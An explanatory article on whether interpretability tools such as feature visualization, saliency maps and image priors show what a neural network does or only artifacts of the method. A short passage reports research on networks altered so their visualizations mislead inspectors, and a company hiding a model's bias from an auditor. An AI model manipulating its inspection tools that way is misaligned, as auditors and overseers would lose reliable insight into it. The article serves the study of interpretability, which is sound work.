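# Do explanations of neural networks show the network or the method? Testing interpretation tools when nobody is trying to deceive

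## What do explanation tools claim to show, and when is the result an artifact?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through many simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. In image networks, a unit can also mean a whole channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image. One channel might detect vertical edges wherever they appear. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, but nobody can tell how the network works by reading the millions of weights that result.

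Interpretability research tries to make those numbers readable. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, counts any process that characterizes a system's computations in human-understandable terms as an interpretability method. Ideally, such a method would characterize the network's computational strategy, meaning the features it extracts from natural input (the kind it was built for, such as ordinary photographs) and the steps it uses to turn those features into an output. Two networks with different strategies can label cats equally well in a test. One might use ears and fur, while the other relies largely on the sofas where people photograph cats. The second network would do worse on photographs of cats outdoors.

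*Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post, describes how the first layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called Inception-V1, detect edges, which later layers use to detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. This has become a standard account of how image networks work, and *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives much the same one. Both illustrate it with pictures from an interpretability tool, so it matters how reliable the tool is.

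### Four kinds of explanation

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen unit, and researchers present it as a picture of what the unit detects. Most feature visualizations come from activation maximization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The result is often an image that no camera could have taken.

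To find a unit's top-activating examples, a researcher runs a whole dataset through the network, records the unit's activation for each item, and displays the few natural inputs with the highest values. If they all contain bicycle wheels, the unit looks like a wheel detector.

An attribution map, or saliency map, scores how much each part of a photograph contributed to a single output and shows the scores as a heat map. A map for the label "cat" might highlight the ears.

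Researchers use sparse autoencoders because many single units react to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each item as a candidate feature and then try to find out what it stands for, usually from the examples that activate it most. The choice of what to display from those examples matters. For a vision transformer (an image network that cuts its input into patches), *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features from early layers were often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. The full photographs were therefore uninformative, so the researchers displayed the patches instead.

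These outputs all depend on the network, but also on the tool's optimizer, dataset, scoring rule or dictionary. An artifact is a property of the explanation that comes from the tool rather than from how the network processes natural input.

The best-known example of an artifact comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a then-standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a worse form of the same problem. A statistical correction fixes the salmon result, but it does not help when several incompatible explanations fit one network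 equally well, or when a tool measures something other than what the researcher's claim is about.

That last mismatch is the main risk in feature visualization. The synthetic image does activate the unit strongly, which anyone can check by feeding it back into the network. The artifact comes from the further claim that the image depicts what the unit responds to in photographs.

### What researchers expected of the pictures

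Activation maximization, which searches for the input that most excites a unit, goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). Erhan and colleagues claimed only that this input "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", and they hoped such pictures would help researchers "understand the nature of the functions learned by the network". Some of their results supported this. On networks trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) or patches of natural images (12 by 12 pixels), they started the search from nine different random images, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern, so each unit seemed to have a single input that excited it most. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they wrote that it was "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of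 a higher-layer unit as images grew larger.

Eight years later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet, which takes full-sized photographs, and made stronger claims for it. They called it "one of the most promising and developed research directions" for making networks interpretable, and argued that it could show "what a model is really looking for" because it separates causes from correlates. This is a good argument. Suppose the photographs that most activate a unit all show dogs on grass. Nobody can tell from the photographs alone whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. But when an optimizer builds an image from scratch, nothing pushes it to add grass unless grass raises the activation.

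But the argument establishes only that the painted features cause the activation in the painted image. It doesn't establish that the same features cause activation in photographs, which the optimizer never used. Olah and his co-authors wrote that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they wanted other tools alongside it. The blog post was less cautious and described the work as visualizing what every neuron in the model detects. In a follow-up, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google Research conceded that the earlier work was missing an important explanation of how these neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

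Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that pictures of a single unit, whether synthetic images or the examples that activate it most, can encourage three misleading assumptions: that the picture is representative of the unit's behavior, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the unit's behavior is representative of the network's.

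One example of an unrepresentative picture comes from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. If a unit responds to visual static, images in which every pixel varies at random around a middle grey, a search for its "optimal" input may return a plain grey square. When each pixel follows a bell curve centered on grey, the single most probable image has every pixel exactly at the center, but with many pixels, almost no sample comes near that image. For *n* independent pixels with standard deviation σ, a typical sample lies about σ√*n* from the grey square, which for 10,000 pixels is a hundred standard deviations. The optimizer has found the true maximum, but it looks nothing like the images that the unit responds to in use.

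Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments that remove units as evidence against the idea that a unit has its own part of the task. One team had found a "sentiment neuron" in a language network, a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched it off, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed, presumably because other units carried the same information. In earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos had trained image networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds differently to different classes of image. The networks still worked with much less selectivity, and some performed better. Selective units may still matter in ordinary networks, but finding units that seem to represent nameable things is weak evidence about how a network gets its results, even if the description of each unit is accurate.

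### Faithful or merely plausible

Such pictures persuade people because they look right, but they can still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the usual distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, Olah and his co-authors show a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Because this combination is odd, a picture that left out the cars would be more plausible but less faithful.

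An explanation is dangerous when its plausibility is high but its faithfulness is low. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because the explanation makes the prediction seem better supported than it is.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot catch such cases. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the reasoning they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn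 to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Leavitt and Morcos likewise argue that a striking graphic can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents anything faithfully.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a persistent critic will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

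### When nobody is trying to deceive

Some research on unreliable explanations concerns cheating, such as a company hiding a bias in its model from an auditor. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that it is possible to build networks whose feature visualizations are unrelated to their behavior on natural images. But most networks have not been manipulated this way, and the paper treats as more pressing the question of whether visualizations also mislead in the non-adversarial case. In that case, the model has been trained in the ordinary way for its task, nobody has altered it to mislead whoever inspects it, and the researcher honestly follows the method as published.

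Images produced by activation maximization may still be artifacts. Training shapes a unit's activations on natural images but leaves them largely unconstrained on other images, which the method can also search. Olah and colleagues found that without added constraints, the search ends in noisy, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit but do not occur in real life. Researchers add constraints to keep the image recognizable, but these also shape the result. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proposes a new way of generating these images, warns that hand-designed constraints may introduce external biases.

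### What a sanity check can establish

Nobody has a list of the correct explanations for a large network to compare a tool's output with, so researchers rely on sanity checks. A sanity check tests whether a method has a property that any faithful method must have. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), for example, argues that a saliency method must be sensitive to a model's weights to be useful for debugging it, since the weights hold what the model has learned.

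If every faithful method has some property, a method that lacks it is not faithful. Having the property shows very little, because an unfaithful method might have it too. Geirhos and colleagues compare the check to an X-ray, where a visible fracture is evidence of a problem but a clean image does not guarantee that a blood test would come back normal.

A failed test counts against a method only if a faithful method would have passed in the same set-up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data and the task, so a method can fail on one task and pass on another. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, so one failure does not make a tool worthless for every purpose.

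An explanation is best treated as a guess until it has been tested. Räuker and colleagues write that interpretability techniques "generate hypotheses - not conclusions", and a test supports a hypothesis only for the kind of data on which it was run. Leavitt and Morcos add that a test must be able to separate a property of the method from a property of the network. For example, a saliency method that would draw the same outlines whatever the model had learned is acting as an edge detector. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), methods that intervene on a network's internals more often yield claims that an experiment could refute, but a claim good enough for debugging would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and current methods often fall short of that.

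Researchers have devised tests for ordinary networks to answer a few questions. Does the network process a synthetic picture as it processes photographs? Can people use the picture to predict what the network does? How much does a unit's strongest input reveal about its other responses? Are real examples a safer guide? Would the same explanation appear for an untrained network? Does the explanation point to anything the output depends on?

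## How does an optimizer turn a unit into a picture, and what does it add?

### From noise to picture

Activation maximization works like training with the roles reversed. In training, a program adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. In activation maximization, the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the image. Write *x* for the image, as a long list of pixel values, and *f*(*x*) for the activation of the chosen unit. The program starts with random noise and computes the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), which gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a small distance in the direction that raises the activation:

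*x* ← *x* + η∇*f*(*x*)

The researcher picks the step size η, and the program repeats the update hundreds of times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every picture. The result may not be the image with the highest possible activation, because the program climbs towards a local peak, where any small change lowers the activation. A different starting image can lead to a different peak.

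The researcher also has to choose *f*. For the "cat" output of a classifier, it could be the raw score for "cat" or the probability that the network computes from the scores of all the classes. The two give different pictures. The probability also rises when the other scores fall, so an optimizer can get a high probability from an image that contains little of a cat but looks unlike the other classes. Olah and his co-authors, in *Feature Visualization*, preferred raw scores because the pictures had better visual quality, though they were not sure that the effect of the other scores explained the difference.

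The plain procedure produces noisy images, so most researchers add two changes. One is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly, by a random amount, before every step. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's internal grid gets stronger on one step and weaker on the next, while a pattern that works at any nearby position keeps getting stronger. The program is now maximizing the average activation over many transformed copies rather than *f*(*x*) itself. If a unit requires an exact angle, random rotation makes the correct picture harder to produce.

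The other change is in how the program stores the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad shifts between light and dark to stripes one pixel wide. In a Fourier parameterization, the program stores the strength and position of each wave and updates those numbers instead of the pixels. Researchers usually scale the waves so that a typical step changes the broad shapes more than the fine stripes. Zhu and Cangelosi write that this inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts, but Olah and his co-authors point out that the change of coordinates leaves the function's peaks where they were. It changes only which direction is steepest, and therefore which peak the program climbs and how fast. Fine stripes still form if the gradient keeps strengthening them. Two careful researchers can therefore maximize the same function for the same unit and get different pictures.

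### A term that natural data never use

A unit with only two inputs is enough to show how a correct maximum can mislead. Suppose its activation is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = relu(*x*₁) + 3·relu(*x*₂ − 1),

where relu replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged. Think of *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the amounts of two visual patterns in an image, say stripes and dots, and suppose that in natural data both amounts lie between 0 and 1. Then *x*₂ − 1 is never positive, the second term is always zero, and the activation equals *x*₁. Anyone who studied the unit on natural data would call it a stripe detector, and would be right.

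Suppose an optimizer can search up to 2 on both axes. The activation is highest at (2, 2), where it is 2 + 3·(2 − 1) = 5, although no natural input raises it above 1. Stripes, at twice their natural limit, contribute 2, and dots contribute the other 3, even though dots don't affect the unit in any natural input. A picture of this point would show stripes and dots at full strength, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the unit detects both.

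Where gradient ascent ends depends on where it starts. At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (1, 0), because a small increase in dots doesn't change the activation. The program therefore adds only stripes and ends at (2, 0.5) with an activation of 2. At (0.5, 1.2) the gradient is (1, 3), so the program adds dots three times as fast as stripes. With a step size of 0.1, the dots reach their limit after three steps, when the activation is 3.8, and the stripes reach theirs after fifteen. A researcher who ran both starts and kept the result with the higher activation would keep the one from (0.5, 1.2), which is misleading.

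Training on natural data would not remove the dots term. Training changes a weight only as far as the weight affects the error, and the factor 3 has no effect while the term is zero, so it can keep whatever value it had.

Geirhos and colleagues deliberately built this situation into a real network. In one layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, they gave every unit an extra term with a threshold just above what natural images reach. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than natural images do, so they crossed the threshold. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. An ordinary network has no such added terms, but the gap between activations from visualizations and from natural images existed before the researchers modified the network.

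The same gap limits the causal argument for these pictures. In the two-input unit, raising the amount of dots from 1 to 2 raises the activation by 3, but no natural input contains that many dots. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of a family of units in Inception-V1, extends the causal argument to every pixel that changed from the starting noise. That needs a qualification when the program works with waves, because strengthening one wave changes pixels all over the image, including some where the change does not raise the activation.

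### Where the fine patterns come from

The noise in a plain visualization consists of high-frequency patterns, meaning stripes, dots and checkerboards that repeat every few pixels. It comes partly from the way image networks shrink an image as they process it.

Many layers use strided convolution, in which a small window of weights moves across the image and skips positions. A window three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall inside two windows, so they receive two contributions to their gradient when the program traces the activation back to the pixels. Pixels 2, 4 and 6 receive only one. In two dimensions the counts are four, two and one, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern unrelated to what the unit detects. Pooling layers have a similar effect. A common type passes on only the largest number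 in each small block, so the gradient reaches one position per block and is zero at the rest. Every update adds a little of this pattern to the image.

Olah and his co-authors thought this was an important part of the explanation, but said that they did not fully understand the patterns. Another part is that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the program can raise the activation a lot by changing each one by an amount too small to see, always in the direction that raises it. Researchers use the same method to make adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. The name comes from computer security, but a researcher who isn't trying to deceive anyone gets much the same thing by running activation maximization without constraints.

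### Four times the response of a face

TRIBE v2, a network from Meta, predicts the activity a video would produce at about 20,000 points on the surface of a person's brain. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, treated seven whole brain regions as units and generated still images to maximize each region's predicted response. To avoid images that excite the brain in general, they subtracted the average predicted response everywhere else. They ran the optimizer five times per region, from different random starts, for 3,000 steps each time.

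Neuroscientists know roughly what these regions respond to, so the pictures can be checked against independent evidence, which is rare in this field. All five pictures for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, contained features such as eyes, noses and mouths. The pictures for a region that responds to motion contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The pictures for the region that responds to places were less clear. They showed fields of parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to call scenes.

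The strength of the response is more troubling. The best synthetic face picture produced a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area, about four times the 0.080 produced by a photograph of a real face. The comparison uses only one photograph, and the most effective of a thousand portraits would probably have narrowed the gap. Both numbers are also the network's predictions, since nobody showed the pictures to people in a scanner. But they fit what Geirhos and colleagues saw in image classifiers, and Bladon and Bent describe the pictures as super-stimuli rather than typical examples.

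They also ran the optimization in color, which gave the program three times as many numbers to adjust. The result was still recognizably a face, but a fine pink and teal texture covered it. It scored 0.343, almost the same as the clean greyscale picture's 0.339, so you can't tell from the scores which picture has the texture. Bladon and Bent regard the greyscale score as the better measure of the response to faces. That is plausible, but they reached that view by looking at the pictures.

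### Settings chosen by eye

The pictures in papers usually depend on several such choices. Geirhos and colleagues are unusually open about this. In a figure that compares three units before and after manipulation, they stopped the optimization when the picture "visually looked best", because there is no principled way to choose. They used 512 steps for each unit in the ordinary network, and 6, 32 and 6 steps in the manipulated one. Longer runs gave similar pictures with harsher colors, so the choice probably did no harm here.

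Bladon and Bent used the same settings for all seven regions and showed all five runs for each, which is good practice. But they replaced one of the face pictures in the grid of results with the clearest face their program had ever produced. They explain that the picture with the highest activation is not always the easiest to recognize, and recommend choosing representative pictures by inspection.

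This is harmless in an illustration, but it weakens the picture as evidence. Suppose a researcher tries ten stopping points for each of five starting images, and publishes the one picture out of fifty that looks most like a dog. The picture looks like a dog partly because the researcher was selecting for dogs. This is the same error as in the dead salmon study, except that here nobody counts the comparisons. Selecting by eye also favors plausible pictures over faithful ones. If the unit responds to something people don't recognize, the researcher will probably discard the most faithful of the fifty pictures.

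The optimizer's settings can change what people conclude about a unit, as well as how the picture looks. In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimized picture for one GoogLeNet unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several pictures at once and rewarded the program for making them different from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers revised their description to fur texture. Photographs broadly supported this description, including one of a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Rewarding variety corrected a mistake here, but the researchers warn that it can also make unrelated things appear, such as eyes. A viewer can't tell from such a picture alone whether an eye in it comes from the unit or the reward.

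Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found that enlarging the input image changed how the picture was composed, and that different random runs could bring out different aspects of what a network had learned. The method was much less useful on medical scans than on ordinary photographs, and networks could become more accurate while their pictures became harder to interpret. A researcher can recognize a good picture of a dog, but it is less obvious what a good picture would look like for a scan, so adjusting the settings until one appears is riskier.

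Researchers can avoid some of these choices by fixing the settings before looking at any results, using them for every unit, and showing the runs that failed. They still have to choose the settings, including the assumptions about natural images that most methods build in.

### Why a strange picture may be true

There is a serious argument against removing the fine patterns as noise. The network may use patterns that people cannot see, in which case the cleaned-up picture looks plausible but is less faithful to the network than the ugly one.

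Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made this case with an experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose there are two classes, labeled *y* = +1 or −1, and *g* averages zero over the data. The feature is useful if the average of *y*·*g*(*x*) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after the worst possible small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but small changes can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label. "Has floppy ears" is probably robust. A faint texture that cameras happen to record more often with dogs than with cats would be non-robust, but training a network only to predict labels doesn't favor the ears over the texture.

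To find out whether such features exist, the researchers altered each training photograph, say of a dog, very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a chosen target class, say "frog". They stored the altered photograph with the label "frog", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these relabelled photographs and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

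The new network learned a good deal from the tiny alterations, which it would not have done if they were meaningless quirks of the network that produced them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the target classes had been random, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a few broad classes, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

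Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little visible information leaked into the random labels, but a second version of the experiment avoids this problem. They chose the target classes by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was given the target class "frog". A network that relied on the visible content would learn to call dogs frogs and would get almost every test photograph wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the network must have learned from the invisible alterations. What it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs, or it would not have helped on the test.

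Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if networks rely on patterns like these, a method that forces explanations to look natural hides some of what the network uses. They argue that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people, and that the remedy is to train networks differently.

### Networks that give clearer pictures

One way to do this is adversarial training. At each step, the program looks for the small change to a photograph that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets the altered photograph right. This makes the network rely less on non-robust features, because the alterations make those features misleading.

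In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks both adversarially and in the ordinary way, then ran activation maximization on units in the layer just before the output. They used no random shifts, no penalty on fine patterns and no clean-up afterwards. The pictures from the ordinary networks usually looked meaningless, and often seemed barely changed from the starting image. The adversarially trained networks produced recognizable objects and textures. A given unit produced the same concept from different starting images, and that concept matched the test photographs that activated the unit most.

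They also tried altering one photograph until its activations in that layer nearly matched those of a different photograph. With an ordinary network this was easy, and the altered photograph still looked like itself. With an adversarially trained network, they could get a close match only by making large changes, which made the altered photograph visibly resemble the other one.

These results show that the architecture alone cannot explain the fine patterns. Both kinds of network had the same architecture, with the same strides and pooling layers, and the optimizer was the same. Only the learned weights differed, yet only one set of pictures was a mess.

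Adversarial training would clean up the pictures whether the mess showed the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found or was an artifact, so the cleaner pictures can't be used to decide between the two. It trains the network on images slightly outside the natural range, where ordinary training doesn't constrain the network's responses, so it can suppress a stray response like the dots term as well as a useful but invisible feature. The clear pictures are also limited evidence about ordinary networks, because an adversarially trained network has learned different things and is usually less accurate. In one recent comparison on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network got 87.8% of unaltered photographs right, while the ordinary network got 94.1%.

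That comparison comes from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, in which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule, so the main finding held up, though somewhat more weakly in the harder, fixed-rule version. But they argue that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns in the data, while others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights.

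To tell whether the alterations exploited patterns in the data or blind spots in the original network, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. Alterations that exploit patterns in the data should also affect these networks, while those that exploit blind spots should mostly not. Following a design that Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019, the researchers then made alterations that fooled the original network but had little effect on the others, and repeated the relabeling experiment with those. Accuracy dropped to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with a fixed rule, about what guessing would give.

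The bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored the altered images, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time. The bugs kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This suggests that the random shifts and rotations in activation maximization probably remove blind spots more readily than predictive patterns, which is a better reason to use them than that they make nicer pictures.

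The size of the alteration affects which kind is more common. When no pixel could change by more than 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of successful alterations had little effect on the other networks. When the limit was 8 levels, only 0.2% did. Larger changes therefore relied almost entirely on patterns that the networks shared, which gives some support to the view that strange pictures are true. But these were still photographs with faint alterations, and a visualization that starts from noise ends up much farther from any photograph.

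### Telling an alien feature from an artifact

The picture alone can't show whether the dots are an artifact or a real feature that people would overlook. Suppose the dots term in the two-input unit is replaced with 3·relu(*x*₂), and natural images contain dots only faintly, in amounts between 0 and 0.1. Dots then contribute up to 0.3 to the activation on natural data, where stripes contribute up to 1. An optimizer allowed to go up to 2 again ends at (2, 2) and paints stripes and dots at full strength. This picture is identical to the original unit's, even though the dots are a real feature for the new unit and an artifact for the original. It also exaggerates the dots' share of the activation, which is 6 out of 8 in the picture and less than a quarter in a natural image that has the most of both.

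Telling them apart requires evidence from natural inputs. If the pattern is a real feature, photographs contain it in varying amounts, however faint, and the unit's activation varies with those amounts. Removing the pattern from photographs should then change the activation. Erasing the dots from every natural input would lower the modified unit's activation by up to 0.3 and leave the original unit's activation unchanged.

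Retraining gives a second line of evidence, because a pattern that belongs to the data should affect networks that start from different random weights. Preferably, these networks should also differ in architecture, since networks with the same strides may share the same checkerboards without having learned them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their relabeled images, and those that learned the most from the images were also the ones that the original alterations fooled most often, as one would expect if the alterations carried real information that some architectures pick up better than others. The relabeling experiment is the most demanding test for a pattern linked to a class, because a network could not learn to recognize frogs from a pattern that reflected only another network's blind spot.

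A pattern that fails these tests is probably an artifact, particularly if it also disappears when the researcher changes the starting image or the step count. Instability alone is weaker evidence, because a unit that responds to several different things can produce several accurate pictures. A network may also use a pattern that no other network learns. A researcher who relied on retraining would wrongly dismiss that pattern, and only its effect on ordinary photographs would show that it was real.

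## Does a natural-looking picture show the network or the image prior?

An image prior is an assumption about what natural images look like, such as that neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. Researchers build priors into their methods because pictures made without one are often unreadable. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the activation. Write *s*(*x*) for the activation of the unit, or of whatever other feature the researcher is studying. The optimizer then looks for the image that maximizes

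*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *R*(*x*) is large for images that look unnatural by some chosen standard, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is close to zero, the picture fills with fine patterns. If λ is very large, the optimizer returns the image with the smallest penalty, which is the same image for every unit in the network. Any setting in between gives a picture that depends partly on the unit and partly on *R*.

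Even a correct prior can make a picture worse. The two-input unit from earlier responds to the amount of stripes, plus three times the amount of dots beyond 1, and natural images never contain more than 1 of either. Let *R* be the total amount by which stripes and dots exceed 1, and suppose the optimizer maximizes the activation minus a penalty of λ*R*. With λ = 2, stripes above 1 add 2 to the penalty for every 1 they add to the activation, so the stripes stop at 1. Dots above 1 add 3 to the activation for every 2 they add to the penalty, so an optimizer that starts with slightly more than 1 raises them to their limit of 2. The picture now shows twice as many dots as stripes, for a unit that detects only stripes in natural images. With λ = 4, the dots fall back to 1 but no further, because below 1 they affect neither the activation nor the penalty, so the picture still contains dots left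 over from the starting image.

### From smoothness penalties to image generators

Early on, some researchers simply penalized differences between neighboring pixels, and others blurred the image during optimization. Both methods remove fine noise, but also any fine texture that the unit responds to.

In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues used an image generator instead. A generator is a separate network that has learned from existing images to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a new image. The optimizer changes the code *z*, rather than the pixels, in the direction that raises *s*(*G*(*z*)), where *G*(*z*) is the image the generator makes from *z*. Every picture is therefore one the generator can produce. These pictures look much more natural, but if the generator has only learned to produce whole dogs, the picture for a unit that responds to floppy ears will probably show a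 whole dog. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) calls it a key drawback of generators that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) uses a much weaker prior. Its method, MACO, stores the image as waves, like a Fourier parameterization, but fixes each wave's strength, or magnitude, at a value typical of natural images. The optimizer can change only the waves' positions, or phases. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that each magnitude is averaged over a set of natural images, such as the large photograph collection ImageNet. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimize. It also removes the need to choose λ, since fine stripes can never become stronger than they are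 in the average photograph.

An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like blotchy clouds, so the prior supplies no objects. If a dog appears in a MACO picture, the optimizer must have put it there by following the network's gradient. But every MACO picture has the same mix of coarse and fine detail, whatever unit it depicts, so that mix is not evidence about the network. The fixed magnitudes also prevent MACO from producing some images, even if the unit responds to them. For example, an image filled with evenly spaced stripes needs one wave to be far stronger than the rest, which MACO does not allow.

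Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognize objects mainly from the phases. That is a good reason to expect pictures people can read, but the network may use the magnitudes too. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) tried MACO for a related task, in which the optimizer starts from a real photograph and exaggerates what a unit responds to. With the magnitudes fixed at those of the photograph, the results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with free magnitudes, and the paper describes MACO as over-constrained in that setting.

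### Matching the features of real photographs

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues propose, collects reference images and adjusts the picture until the network's earlier layers respond to it much as they respond to the references. It doesn't maximize the activation. For a class such as "dog", the references are 50 random training photographs with that label. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 photograph patches with the highest average activation, each from a different photograph.

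To compare the responses, the program sorts each channel's activations over all positions in the image. Suppose a channel detects noses and has only four positions. In the reference photographs, which show one nose each, the sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 6. Activation maximization tends to repeat a pattern that activates the channel, so it might cover the picture in noses and get 6, 6, 6 and 6. VITAL's loss is the average squared difference between the two lists, here (36 + 36 + 25 + 0)/4 = 24.25, and the optimizer can lower it by removing the extra noses. Sorting discards the positions, so the loss for this channel is the same wherever the nose is. That probably contributes to the faults Görgün and colleagues report, such as unrealistic structure in a picture of a Persian cat.

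For inner units, this matching can pick up irrelevant content. A unit that detects beaks may have reference patches full of grass, because birds often stand on grass, and VITAL would then put grass in the picture. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the target unit to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to it. Grass that does not contribute to the beak unit gets a score near zero, so it has almost no effect on the match. The faithfulness of the picture is therefore limited by that of the attribution method.

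When visualizing whole classes, the standard version of VITAL leaves out the relevance scores. When the researchers added them for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed only the cap and the color of the spores, while the unweighted picture showed the whole mushroom. They acknowledge a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Without relevance scores, the procedure doesn't use the class unit. The optimizer matches earlier layers to photographs that people labeled "agaric", so the picture would be the same even if the network's last layer classified every agaric as a bus.

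The researchers compared VITAL with activation maximization in a Fourier parameterization, with MACO, and with DeepInversion, an older method that raises the class score while also matching some feature statistics. They gave the pictures both to the network that the pictures were meant to explain and to CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text. For ResNet-50, these are the shares of pictures that each network assigned to the intended class:

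| Method | Target network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% |

The target network's score is a weak test of faithfulness. A picture of "dog" fails if the network labels it as something else, but an adversarial example that looks like static would pass. CLIP's score measures plausibility, meaning whether a different network recognizes the object people would expect. For a vision transformer called ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized 68.2% of VITAL's pictures and 64.8% of real photographs. Being easier to recognize than a photograph of the same thing makes a picture useful as an icon, but not more faithful to the network.

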